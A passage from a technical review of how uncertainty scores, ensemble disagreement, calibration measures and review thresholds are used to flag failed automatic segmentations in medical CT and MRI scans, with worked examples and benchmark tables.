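| Entropy, tumour average | 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Dice risk | 0.70 | 6 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Mutual information, tumour average | 0.68 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Mutual information, whole scan | 0.26 | 9 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Expected entropy, tumour average | −0.04 | 34 | 9 | 6.1 |
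| Entropy, whole scan | −0.26 | 32 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Expected entropy, whole scan | −0.36 | 39 | 5 | 7.0 |

The coefficient of variation did best, but its lead is small. With 67 patients, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.82, so the order of the top four scores could easily differ in another group.

Sahlsten and colleagues report that their approach correctly predicted segmentation quality in 86.6% of cases (58 of 67 patients). A rule that never flagged anyone would have been right for 55. Four of the five patients flagged by the CV threshold were true failures, so the score is informative. But the threshold missed 8 of the 12 failures, so it would be a weak safeguard.

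They also simulated sending patients to an expert at three increasingly strict settings, based on cross-validation Dice scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. With the coefficient of variation and 300 predictions, the 0.80 setting sent nobody to the expert. The 0.85 setting sent 20 patients, and the remaining 47 had a mean Dice score of 0.769, compared with 0.720 for all 67. These figures imply that the 20 referred masks averaged about 0.60, so the coefficient of variation had picked out worse masks than average. The 0.90 setting sent 65 patients and left two, with a mean Dice score of 0.876.

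The remaining masks were less accurate than expected from the cross-validation scores, and Sahlsten and colleagues report that all their scores tended to be overconfident on the new patients. The networks also had an easier task than they would have in a clinic, because the researchers had cropped every scan around the expert's outline of the tumour, so the networks didn't have to search the whole scan for it.

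### The effect of size

In the Texas patients, masks with higher entropy over the whole scan tended to be better, the opposite of what was expected. Tumour size is a likely reason. A network is usually uncertain along the border, and a large tumour has more border, so its total entropy is higher. Large structures also tend to have higher Dice scores.

In the earlier example of cubes outlined one voxel too small on every side, the Dice score was 0.84 for a side of 20 and 0.95 for a side of 60. If only the missing layer is uncertain, the large cube has almost ten times the total uncertainty, because its layer contains 20,888 voxels and the small cube's contains 2,168. Ranking by total uncertainty would therefore flag the large cube first, even though its Dice score is higher.

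Averaging uncertainty over the structure reverses the effect. The uncertain layer makes up 27% of the small cube and 10% of the large one, so average uncertainty is higher for the small cube, which has the lower Dice score. The average reflects only size here, even though it appears to detect errors. A department could get the same result by running the network only once and flagging small structures.

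This may help explain why expected entropy did much better in the Bayesian QuickNAT study, which pooled brain structures of very different sizes, than for throat tumours. But the tumours also vary in size, so some of the correlation for the CV and the tumour averages could come from size too. Comparing the scores among tumours of similar volume would show how much.

### After surgery

Holtzman Gazit, Faran and colleagues (2022), in *Post-operative glioblastoma multiforme segmentation with uncertainty estimation*, found mostly weaker correlations in a harder task, outlining what remained of brain tumours after surgery. They used 270 scans for training and 70 for testing. They trained two networks together and measured uncertainty as the divergence between the networks' probabilities. For each test scan, they calculated the median uncertainty within the tissue and the share of its voxels with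 uncertainty above zero. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with the Dice score, which should be negative if the measure is useful.

| Tissue | Median uncertainty | Share of voxels above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | −0.39 | −0.27 |
| Cavity left by surgery | −0.64 | −0.49 |
| Dead tissue in the tumour | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Enhancing tissue | 0.62 | −0.40 |

The value of 0.62 is probably missing a minus sign, since the paper also reports that less accurate segmentations had higher uncertainty. As printed, it would mean that more uncertain outlines of enhancing tissue tended to be more accurate. The correlations for dead tissue were not statistically significant.

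Two features of the study may have weakened the correlations. First, training penalised the networks for disagreeing, which could have removed some of the disagreement that would have revealed errors. Second, the expert masks were inconsistent. When three annotators outlined the same 10 scans, their average Dice score with one another was only 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the tissue. A low Dice score in the test may therefore reflect an unusual expert mask, which no uncertainty score could predict.

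### Calibration

Some researchers judge uncertainty by calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. In an example from *Comparing Bayesian models for organ contouring in head and neck radiotherapy* (Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues, 2022), if a well-calibrated model labels 100 voxels as an organ with a probability of 70%, about 70 of them should belong to the organ.

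The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap. The software sorts the *N* voxels into bins by predicted probability, and for each bin *m* it compares the average probability *c_m* with the share of voxels *a_m* that really belong to the structure:

ECE = Σ_m (*n_m* / *N*) |*c_m* − *a_m*|

where *n_m* is the number of voxels in the bin. Suppose 100 voxels have a predicted probability of 0.70 and 60 of them are muscle, while another 300 have a probability of 0.95 and 291 of them (97%) are muscle. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.02, so the ECE is (100 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.02) / 400 = 0.04.

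A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for locating errors. If it labels 1,000 border voxels as muscle with a probability of 0.70 and 700 of them are muscle, its ECE is zero, but nothing distinguishes the 300 wrong voxels from the rest. Conversely, making a two-class model's probabilities more extreme can severely worsen its calibration without changing how its voxels rank by entropy, as long as the probabilities keep their order and their symmetry around one half.

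Mody and colleagues found a difference of this kind between two networks that outline organs in the head and neck. One used dropout, and the other drew its weights from a bell-shaped distribution for each run. Their ECEs were similar, so ECE did not show that the second network was uncertain about more of the wrong regions and more of the correct ones. With the second network, a reviewer would miss fewer errors but spend more time on good outlines.

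Good calibration across a collection of scans can also hide poor calibration in individual patients. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to many voxels in two patients, and 95% of these voxels belong to the tumour in one patient but only 65% in the other. If the two patients have equally many such voxels, the average is 80%, which matches the model's probability. Jungo and colleagues found that their brain tumour segmentation networks were well calibrated over all 160 patients together, but for fewer than 40% of the patients individually. For the whole tumour, the networks were underconfident in 39% of patients and overconfident in 25%.

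The ECE depends on which voxels a study counts. Jungo and colleagues included the whole brain, most of which is easy to label, and most of their ECEs for the whole tumour were between 0.009 and 0.016. Wong and colleagues counted only voxels that belonged to the tumour or had a predicted probability above 0.1, and their ECEs for the same region were 0.09 and 0.23. Jungo and colleagues' lower ECEs therefore do not show that the older networks were better calibrated.

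Wong and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.915 for the enhancing tumour in their less accurate network, and treat it as their main evidence of dangerous overconfidence. This is hard to reconcile with the network's mean Dice score of 0.714. The gap between confidence and accuracy is at most 0.5 for a correctly labelled voxel and at most 1 for a wrong one, so an ECE of 0.915 requires at least 83% of the counted voxels to be wrong. The Dice score over those voxels could then be no higher than 0.29. The calculation may have compared the network's output with the label for a different part of the tumour. If so, the very low entropy reported for this region may also need rechecking. The general warning that a high AUROC over all voxels can hide confident errors in one region does not depend on these figures.

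### Training a network to be uncertain where it is wrong

Most networks learn only to label voxels correctly, and any link between their uncertainty and their errors is a by-product. Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, tried to train for this link directly. At a given uncertainty threshold, every voxel falls into one of four groups:

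| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | *n*_ac | *n*_au |
| Inaccurate | *n*_ic | *n*_iu |

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score (AvU) is the share of voxels that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain:

AvU = (*n*_ac + *n*_iu) / (*n*_ac + *n*_au + *n*_ic + *n*_iu)

Mody and colleagues added a penalty, −ln(AvU), to the usual training loss for wrong labels. The penalty is zero if the network is uncertain about all of its errors and nothing else. Counting voxels above a threshold provides no gradient for training, so they replaced the counts with smooth approximations and averaged the penalty over many thresholds.

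They applied it to a Bayesian network, which draws some of its weights at random for each run, and compared the result with ten other models. These included an ensemble of five ordinary networks and a model trained with label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence by training a network towards probabilities slightly below 1. The training sets had 33 CT scans of the head and neck and 66 MRI scans of the prostate. The table gives the AUROC of entropy for finding wrong voxels.

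| Test scans | Bayesian network | Bayesian network with AvU training | Ensemble | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, same source | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.786 | 0.626 |
| Head and neck, new source | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.567 |
| Prostate, same source | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.832 |
| Prostate, new source | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.795 |

AvU training improved the Bayesian network on all four sets of scans, by a statistically significant but small 0.01 to 0.02. Even then, the network was not clearly better than the ensemble, which did better on two sets and worse on the other two. The ensemble has about three times as many parameters, so AvU training may still appeal to a hospital with limited computing power. It did not reliably help an ordinary network without random weights, perhaps because the penalty needs some existing uncertainty to work.

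Label smoothing had the lowest ECE of all 11 models on both head and neck sets, but the lowest AUROC on all four sets. This is the clearest evidence here that training for calibration can fail to improve error detection. Making every prediction less confident can bring the probabilities closer to the true frequencies, but it also raises uncertainty in correctly labeled voxels.

Mody and colleagues counted only larger errors because they considered very thin ones similar to ordinary differences between experts. They also tested only individual voxels, so the study does not show whether AvU training would improve flags for whole scans.

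As a final measure of quality, AvU has the same weakness as accuracy, because a network that is never uncertain scores 0.95 if 95% of its voxels are accurate. Mody and colleagues saw this in their own results, where an ordinary network had a high AvU because so many of its voxels were accurate and certain. Sahlsten and colleagues report 86.6% on the same measure, applied to patients rather than voxels.

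### What a correlation can show about a flag

A correlation is useful for comparing scores on the same scans, especially when there are too few failures to count. If a score's correlation with Dice is almost zero for one structure, or has the wrong sign, as it did for whole-scan entropy on throat tumours, a department has good reason to try another score first. But a score with a low correlation can still be useful. In the made-up example of 100 scans, the Spearman correlation was −0.06, yet any CV threshold between 10% and 50% would catch both failures with almost no false alarms.

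In the same example, the Pearson correlation of −0.96 came entirely from two complete failures, and the CV had no relation to the Dice score in the other 98 scans. Despite the strong correlation, the CV might not help a hospital find smaller errors, such as a muscle area off by more than 2.5%. Conversely, if a test set contains no real failures, a score may rank good and very good masks correctly, but the test provides no direct evidence of how the score would respond to a missing organ.

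A correlation is also insensitive to single missed cases. Suppose one of the 98 ordinary scans in the example becomes a failure with a Dice score of 0.10, while its CV stays at 4%. The CV now misses one failure in three, but the Pearson correlation is still about −0.79, stronger than the best result for the throat tumours. Finding such a case requires looking at the individual scans or counting the failures on each side of a threshold.

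## Which failures the scores miss

An uncertainty score can miss a failure even when the map of voxel uncertainties shows it. The map has to be reduced to one number before it can be used to flag a scan, and this step, called aggregation, can hide the signs of failure. If the networks all agree on the wrong answer, the map shows no sign of the failure, so no aggregation method can detect it.

### Why an average hides small errors

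The simplest score is the average uncertainty over the whole scan. It rises with the amount of border in the scan, even if every outline is right.

Suppose two scans have a million voxels each. The first shows a large, correctly outlined liver, with 20,000 border voxels at an entropy of 0.5 and no uncertainty elsewhere. Its average entropy is 0.010. The second shows a smaller liver with 10,000 border voxels at the same entropy, but the network has also labelled 1,000 stomach voxels as liver, with an entropy of 0.69. Its average is 0.0057, so the correct segmentation looks nearly twice as uncertain as the one with the error.

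*ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty methods, reports the same effect for lung nodules on CT. Total uncertainty rose with nodule size, whether epistemic, aleatoric or both combined. Dividing by size removed the correlation, although the cube example showed that this can overcorrect.

As with the throat tumours, low total uncertainty may be a sign of a poor segmentation. *Automatic quality control framework for more reliable integration* (2021) deals with white-matter lesions, which are bright spots on brain MRI. Small scattered lesions are hard to outline and often get low Dice scores, but they contain few voxels that can add to the total uncertainty. Low total uncertainty was therefore expected to go with low Dice.

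*Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) tries to correct for size by measuring what fraction of a mask remains as the limit on uncertainty is lowered. If a mask has 1,000 voxels, of which 950 have an uncertainty of at most 0.9 and 900 of at most 0.8, the ratios are 0.95 and 0.90, and their mean is the confidence score. But each ratio is still an average over the mask, with voxels within the limit counted as 1 and the others as 0, so a small structure with an uncertain border will still tend to score lower than a large one.

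### Other ways to aggregate

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain average.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the boundary | Averages only voxels away from the predicted border | Ignores real errors at the border |
| Worst patch | Averages within small blocks and keeps the most uncertain block | One noisy block can flag a good scan |
| Average above a threshold | Ignores voxels below a fixed uncertainty | Can fall when uncertainty rises |
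| Average of the top share | Uses, for example, the most uncertain 10% of voxels | Changes if someone crops the scan |
| Learned combination | Predicts the Dice score from several features of the map and mask | Needs enough scans with expert masks |
| Pairwise Dice | Compares repeated masks directly | Needs several predictions |

Masking the boundary would fix the liver example, because the stomach patch would be the only uncertainty left in either scan. Scoring each scan by its most uncertain block would also fix it. If the wrong voxels form a 10 by 10 by 10 block, the average uncertainty in that block is 0.69, compared with only 0.10 in a block of the same size across a border two voxels thick.

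*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) analyses the faults of the two averages in the middle of the table. The threshold average can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5, voxels with uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 give an average of 0.9, because only the higher one counts. If they rise to 0.95 and 0.55, both count and the average falls to 0.75. The top-share average depends on how much empty background the image includes. In an image of 100 pixels with five at 0.8 and the rest at zero, the top 10% average 0.4. Cropping away 50 empty pixels doubles this to 0.8, although the uncertain region is unchanged.

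### A benchmark on six datasets

Zenk and colleagues compared most of these methods, along with several separate checkers, on five public collections of 3D scans and one simplified 2D collection. They wanted realistic failures, so most of the test sets include scans that differ from the training data.

| Dataset | Training scans | Test scans | What differs in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | Half are low-grade tumours, which were rare in training |
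| Brain tumour, single MRI slices | 939 | 1,565 | Four artificially corrupted copies of each of 313 images |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | Three scanner manufacturers absent from training |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | Other hospitals |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 160 | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | Nothing, but some cases are hard |

Other researchers have added artificially damaged masks to their test sets to get more failures. Zenk and colleagues object that these masks can't test a network's uncertainty because the network didn't produce them.

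For each dataset, 25 U-Nets were trained, using five random seeds for each of five splits of the training data. This allowed the whole comparison to be repeated five times. Each ensemble had five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout used 10 runs (five for kidney tumours). All the entropy-based methods started from predictive entropy.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it for *n* scans, rank them from most to least confident and let *r*_(*i*) be the error of the scan in place *i*, here 1 minus its Dice score. If a hospital accepts only the *k* most confident scans, the selective risk is the average of their errors. The AURC averages this over every possible *k*:

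AURC = (1/*n*) Σ_{*k*=1}^{*n*} [(1/*k*) Σ_{*i*=1}^{*k*} *r*_(*i*)]

Zenk and colleagues use four scans with errors of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72 to explain why they prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) to a correlation. A perfect ranking gives selective risks of 0.10, 0.30, 0.43 and 0.505, and an AURC of 0.335. Swapping the first two scans or the last two lowers the Spearman correlation by the same amount, from 1 to 0.8. But the AURC rises to 0.435 after the first swap, which puts a bad mask at the top of the list, and only to 0.336 after the second, which exchanges two masks that are almost equally bad.

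A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the average error, 0.505 in this example. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if some masks are bad, so *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) subtracts the perfect ranking's AURC. The remainder, called the excess AURC, is how much a better ranking could still lower the AURC. It allows a fairer comparison between hospitals whose scans differ in difficulty.

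The AURC gives great weight to the most confident scans because they appear in nearly every average. With 100 scans, a complete miss adds 0.052 to the AURC if it ranks as the most confident and 0.0001 if it ranks as the least. This weighting suits a measure of missed failures, but one highly confident miss can noticeably change the result on a test set as small as the prostate one.

### Pairwise Dice against the other methods

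The table shows the AURC (lower is better) for five ways of aggregating the predictions of the same ensembles. The masks are identical in every row, so any difference comes from the ranking.

| Aggregation | Brain tumour | Brain slices | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.166 | 0.089 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| Boundary masked | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.303 | 0.137 |
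| Worst patch | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.353 | 0.133 |
| Learned, five features | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.365 | 0.254 | 0.104 |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.084 |

Pairwise Dice did best on all six datasets. Its advantage over average entropy was largest for kidney tumours, where its Spearman correlation with the error was −0.75 and that of average entropy was almost exactly zero. The five networks disagreed about the bad masks, but averaging the entropy lost that information.

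Masking the boundary and taking the worst patch usually helped a little, but neither was reliable. The learned method, a random forest, was second best on most datasets. Its five inputs are the average confidence in the predicted structure, in the background and along the border, the size of the structure, and its number of separate pieces. These worked at least as well as a much larger set of texture and shape features like those in Jungo and colleagues' study. But on the prostate data, the forest's ranking was close to random, probably because it was trained on only 26 scans.

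Pairwise Dice has an advantage because the benchmark measures error with the Dice score. Both are averages over the structures in the scan, so a small tumour counts as much as the kidney around it, whereas it would hardly affect an average over voxels. Zenk and colleagues repeated the comparison with an error measure based on surface distance, and pairwise Dice still ranked first overall.

The next table compares it with the separate checkers and with the most basic score, the average entropy of a single network.

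| Method | Brain tumour | Brain slices | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice, ensemble | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| Pairwise Dice, dropout | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| Quality regression, one network | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.134 | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one network | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.151 |
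| Autoencoder, ensemble | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.193 | 0.258 | 0.374 | 0.147 |
| Average entropy, one network | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.161 |

Monte Carlo dropout with pairwise Dice came second in all six columns. Part of the ensemble's lead over dropout comes from better masks, not better ranking. By Spearman correlation, dropout was slightly ahead for kidney tumours (−0.77 against −0.75) and for the prostate (−0.84 against −0.81). A hospital that can't train five networks would therefore lose little by using dropout if it compares the masks rather than averaging the entropy.

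Quality regression, which predicts the Dice score from the scan and mask, was close behind on brain tumours, hearts and kidney tumours. It did much worse on the prostate and Covid-19 data, which had few training scans, a strong shift, or both. Zenk and colleagues did not balance the range of Dice scores in its training masks, as Robinson and colleagues had, so a version trained on balanced scores might do better. They also left out reverse classification accuracy and the autoencoder that takes the scan into account, so the benchmark doesn't show how those two compare.

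The autoencoder that was tested takes only the mask as input. On brain tumours, the masks it scored as more normal tended to be less accurate. This may be because large tumours are harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct but easier for the network to segment.

A good ranking also cannot make up for bad masks. On the Covid-19 data, even the best method had an AURC of 0.24, so accepted masks had an average Dice score of about 0.76 across all thresholds. Some of that error may come from differences in how hospitals outline lesions.

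### Unfamiliar scans and failed segmentations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan's features lie from those of the training scans. In tests by Zenk and colleagues, it ranked first on most datasets at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but it was among the weaker methods for finding failures.

A detector can flag every unfamiliar scan and still miss segmentation failures. For example, suppose segmentation fails on 5 of 100 scans from a hospital's old scanner and 20 of 100 from its new one. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans flags all 100 from the new scanner. It catches 20 of the 25 failures, but it misses the 5 from the old scanner and raises 80 false alarms. It also doesn't show the expert which of the new scans to check first.

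In the kidney tumour data, the test scans come from the same source as the training scans, so there is no shift to detect, and the distance score had almost no correlation with the error (−0.03). On the Covid-19 data, where the shift is strong, the correlation was −0.43 and the distance score beat quality regression. It sometimes ranked first on these data when error was measured by surface distance instead of Dice.

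González and colleagues mainly tested whether this method recognised outside scans, so their strong results, described earlier, are compatible with the benchmark. A department that has just bought a scanner could use the distance to decide when to start checking more masks, and pairwise Dice to decide which ones to check.

### Spatial patterns of uncertainty

Guarino and colleagues looked for better ways to aggregate when only one uncertainty map is available. They compared methods in ten tests, some on images of lung nodules and cell nuclei and others on images of worms, crops or street scenes. Most of their maps came from Monte Carlo dropout.

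The new scores measure where the uncertainty lies. One uses Moran's I, a statistic for how similar neighbouring values are, to find clusters in the uncertainty map. The score is the share of total uncertainty in those clusters, so it is 0 for scattered noise and 1 if all the uncertainty is clustered. Two similar scores measure the share along sharp edges and the share in regions where uncertainty varies a lot.

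They then combined these scores with ordinary averages, so that each uncertainty map becomes a list of scores, *f_U*. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of several bell-shaped distributions) to the lists from familiar images. The final score, −ln *p*(*f_U*), is high for any map unlike those of familiar images. In principle, it can flag a map with suspiciously little uncertainty, which an ordinary average would not. On real images of cell nuclei, where the network made confident mistakes, the combined score reduced the risk among accepted images.

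The plain average ranked last for finding failures. The method that ranked first counts the pixels in the predicted structure, then averages the uncertainties of that many pixels, choosing the most uncertain ones anywhere in the image. If the network labels 300 of 10,000 pixels as nodule, the score is the average of the 300 highest uncertainties. This method adjusts for the size of the structure but ignores where the uncertain pixels are, so the study's best result for finding failures didn't depend on spatial information. The combined score ranked in the next group.

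The study also supports distinguishing failures from unfamiliar images. Averaging only the uncertainty values above a threshold was among the worst ways to recognise unfamiliar images, but it worked well for finding failures, especially where the errors lay along uncertain borders.

None of this overturns the earlier benchmark. Guarino and colleagues compared ways of summarising an uncertainty map and did not test pairwise Dice, which does not use the map. Their results strengthen the case against using the map's plain average, and they matter most to a hospital that has only one map per scan. A hospital with several predictions per scan still has good reason to begin with pairwise Dice.

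### When all the networks agree

Zenk and colleagues looked at individual failures to see why their best method worked. Several prostate scans showed an endorectal coil (a device placed in the rectum to improve the image), which never appeared in the training scans. The networks segmented these scans badly, each in a different way, so pairwise Dice was low and the failure was easy to detect. The same happened with heart scans from unfamiliar scanners.

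In one kidney tumour case, the ensemble marked masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney that did not exist. Its members agreed on the wrong region, so this was a silent failure. The scan came from the same source as the training data, so there is no obvious reason a check for unfamiliar scans would have flagged it.

Hémon and colleagues show a similar error that their ensemble flagged. Their network labelled part of a large mass beside the left kidney as kidney, giving the kidney a volume of 416 ml when the reference was 96 ml. The single network's entropy stayed low, but the five cross-validation networks disagreed, which flagged the structure. In another case the network found only 26 ml of a 69 ml pancreas, again with low entropy and clear disagreement. An ensemble can therefore expose mistakes even when each network is confident, as long as the networks don't all make the same mistake.

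To miss fewer such failures, a calibrated threshold must flag more of the masks on which the networks agree, and most of those masks are good.

### Detection by structure size

Hémon and colleagues' November 2026 test is large enough to show where detection works. It covers about 25,700 structures in 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from outside the training data. They tested two network designs, one that labels a slice using that slice and its nearest neighbours (2.5D) and one that works on 3D blocks. The table gives the AUROC of several scores for finding structures with a Dice score below 0.7.

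| Score | CT, 2.5D | CT, 3D | MRI, 2.5D | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of five networks | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement between the 2.5D and 3D networks | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of one network | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Predicted volume alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

All the uncertainty scores here are averages over the voxels inside the predicted structure. Averaging only over a strip along its border gave worse results every time. When disagreement among five networks was the score on CT, the 3D design's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.87, which fits the argument that border uncertainty is a poor indicator of serious errors.

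Assuming that the smallest structures had the worst segmentations (last row) identified failures better than the 3D network's entropy did, by a wide margin on MRI. Hémon and colleagues repeated the test within three size groups, with CT and MRI combined, to check that disagreement was not just another measure of size.

| Volume | Design | Share that failed | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, volume |
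|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 ml | 2.5D | 46% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Under 10 ml | 3D | 39% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10–100 ml | 2.5D | 19% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10–100 ml | 3D | 11% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 100 ml or more | 2.5D | 5% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 100 ml or more | 3D | 3% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Disagreement still detected failures well in every group, but volume lost most of its usefulness. These within-group results are better evidence than the pooled correlations in earlier studies. Detection was weakest for the smallest structures, where failures were also the most common. But with a fixed limit of 0.7, many of those failures may be small boundary errors.

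### Structures the model never marked

These figures exclude structures the network missed entirely, because those have no voxels to score. Hémon and colleagues counted them separately as undetectable failures. The 2.5D design had 75 (45 on CT and 30 on MRI), and the 3D design had 88 (53 on CT and 35 on MRI).

Other scores also fail when every network misses an organ. The coefficient of variation divides by the mean volume, which is zero. The Dice score of two empty masks is 0/0, which software often sets to 1, so five networks that all miss the organ appear to agree perfectly. If one of the five finds it, both masks are empty in six of the ten pairs, which score 1, and the other four pairs score 0, so the pairwise Dice is 0.6. Guarino and colleagues' best method also fails when all five miss the organ, because the number of pixels it averages depends on the structure's size, which is zero.

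Missed structures made up only 1.6% of all failures for the 2.5D design and 2.6% for the 3D one, but their share of the unflagged failures grows as experts review more. If experts reviewed the most uncertain 30% of structures from the 3D network, 398 failures would go unflagged, including all 88 missed structures. The other 310 had a mask on which the networks agreed too closely for it to be flagged. These failures are more common, but a missing organ may be a more serious error than a mask with a Dice score of 0.68.

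These figures exclude the opposite error, marking a structure that isn't there. Hémon and colleagues scored only structures present in the reference masks, because those masks do not cover everything in each scan. An extra kidney like the one in Zenk's example could go uncounted.

### More varied networks

One way to address silent failures is to make the ensemble more diverse, but changing only the random seed may not achieve much. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, an ensemble of three networks with different seeds did better than a single network on most measures in 271 brain tumour cases, but the gains were small and were clearest in calibration. The 95th-percentile surface distance fell from 13.6 to 12.1 mm for the enhancing tumour but rose from 3.1 to 4.3 mm for the tumour core.

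Disagreement between networks of different designs might reveal failures better than disagreement between networks of one design, but Hémon and colleagues' results are mixed. Their 2.5D and 3D networks together detected failures less well than five networks of one design, though the comparison is uneven because the pair had fewer networks. The pair was better at judging the 2.5D masks than the 3D ones, probably because the 2.5D network makes more mistakes, so when the two disagree, the 3D mask is often correct.

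Both designs also learned from the same labels, which other programs had partly generated, so changing the design cannot reveal mistakes in those labels. In one chest scan from a treatment-room CT machine, both networks outlined the ribs and vertebrae but numbered them one level off. If two networks shift the numbers in the same direction, their outputs match even though every vertebra is misnumbered.

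Combining programs from different developers catches more failures. The three hippocampus programs in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* caught 91.7% of failures, defined as a Dice score below 0.82 or a 95th-percentile surface distance above 2.5 mm. They missed one or two failures per 100 scans. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to tumours, because the hippocampus is present in nearly everyone and has a fairly predictable shape.

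### Checking the anatomy

Organs missing from the output are simpler to catch. If a CT scan covers the whole abdomen and the output contains no spleen, the software can flag the scan without any measure of uncertainty. Checking the output against a list of expected organs could in principle catch all 88 missed structures, provided that the scanned part of the body is known. Some flags would be false because a surgeon had removed the organ, but an expert could dismiss those in seconds.

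Similar rules could catch some errors that networks agree on. Counting separate pieces might reveal the extra kidney, and a volume limit would flag a kidney of 416 ml, much as a minimum head circumference removed the worst errors in the fetal ultrasound study. For the spine, Hémon and colleagues suggest a processing step that enforces the correct order of the vertebrae. That would repair a skipped or repeated level, but a spine numbered consistently one level off could still pass.

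Rules about anatomy are of little use for tumours and other lesions because nobody knows in advance how many there should be, and an empty mask is the right answer for a healthy patient. Biswas and colleagues found that uncertainty is a less reliable sign of missed lesions than of false ones. If every network misses a lesion, neither the anatomical rules nor the uncertainty score will flag it.

### Adding a separate checker

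A checker that evaluates the finished mask could catch failures on which the ensemble's members agree, but only if it doesn't miss the same ones. If an ensemble misses 20% of failures, a checker misses 30%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 6%. If the checker misses every failure that the ensemble misses, the combination still misses 20%, and the checker only adds false alarms.

Zenk and colleagues ranked the scans by one method at a time, so their benchmark can't show whether combining two methods would catch more failures. Quality regression did nearly as well as pairwise Dice on kidney tumours, the dataset with the silent failure, so it is a reasonable second check there. It was weaker on the prostate and Covid-19 data, where it would probably add more false alarms. A hospital could test a combination on old scans with expert masks by counting how many failures the second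 method catches among those its ensemble left unflagged.

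## Where to set the threshold and what review costs

Lowering the uncertainty threshold catches more failed segmentations but also sends more good ones to the expert. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed failure would do, neither of which the uncertainty score measures.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a mask has a probability *η* of being a failure. Reviewing it costs *r*, and using a failed mask without review costs *L*. The expected cost of accepting the mask is then *ηL*, so review is cheaper if

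*η* > *r* / *L*

Maganti and Gowda credit this rule to a 1970 paper by Chi-Keung Chow. If a check takes four minutes, and a hospital would give up 80 minutes of expert time to avoid using one failed mask, the ratio is 4/80, or 5%. An expert should therefore check every mask with more than a 5% chance of failure.

This version assumes that the reviewer always notices a failure and takes no extra time to fix it. If reviewers notice only a share *s* of failures, the limit becomes *r* / (*sL*), which is 7.1% when *s* is 70%. If they notice every failure but need another 20 minutes to correct each one, the limit is 4 / (80 − 20), or 6.7%. In both cases a review is less worthwhile, so the hospital should flag fewer masks.

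Chow's rule uses a probability of failure, so a hospital can't apply it directly to an uncertainty score such as a variance of 0.2. The hospital first has to count how often masks with similar scores failed on scans that also have expert masks. This count should cover masks with scores close to the threshold, because the rule depends on the failure rate there. If 44% of all flagged masks are failures, the rate among those just above the threshold may be only 10%.

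A similar calculation shows whether a flagging rule is worth using. Compared with reviewing everything, flagging avoids reviewing the accepted masks but misses the failures among them, so it is cheaper only if *r* / *L* is higher than the failure rate among accepted masks. Compared with reviewing nothing, flagging adds one review per flag but catches the failures among the flagged masks, so it is cheaper only if *r* / *L* is lower than the precision.

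In the example of 100 scans at the start, the rule flagged 20 scans, 7 of which were failures, and 3 of the 80 it accepted were failures too. That rule is worthwhile if *r* / *L* is between 3.75% and 35%, meaning that a missed failure is about 3 to 27 times as bad as a review. If it is worse than that, the hospital should review every scan. For a prostate outline that takes 6.4 minutes to review, 27 reviews take nearly three hours. A department that considers a missed failure worse than losing three hours of a doctor's time should therefore keep reviewing every case, unless it finds a better score.

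### How hospitals and researchers choose a threshold

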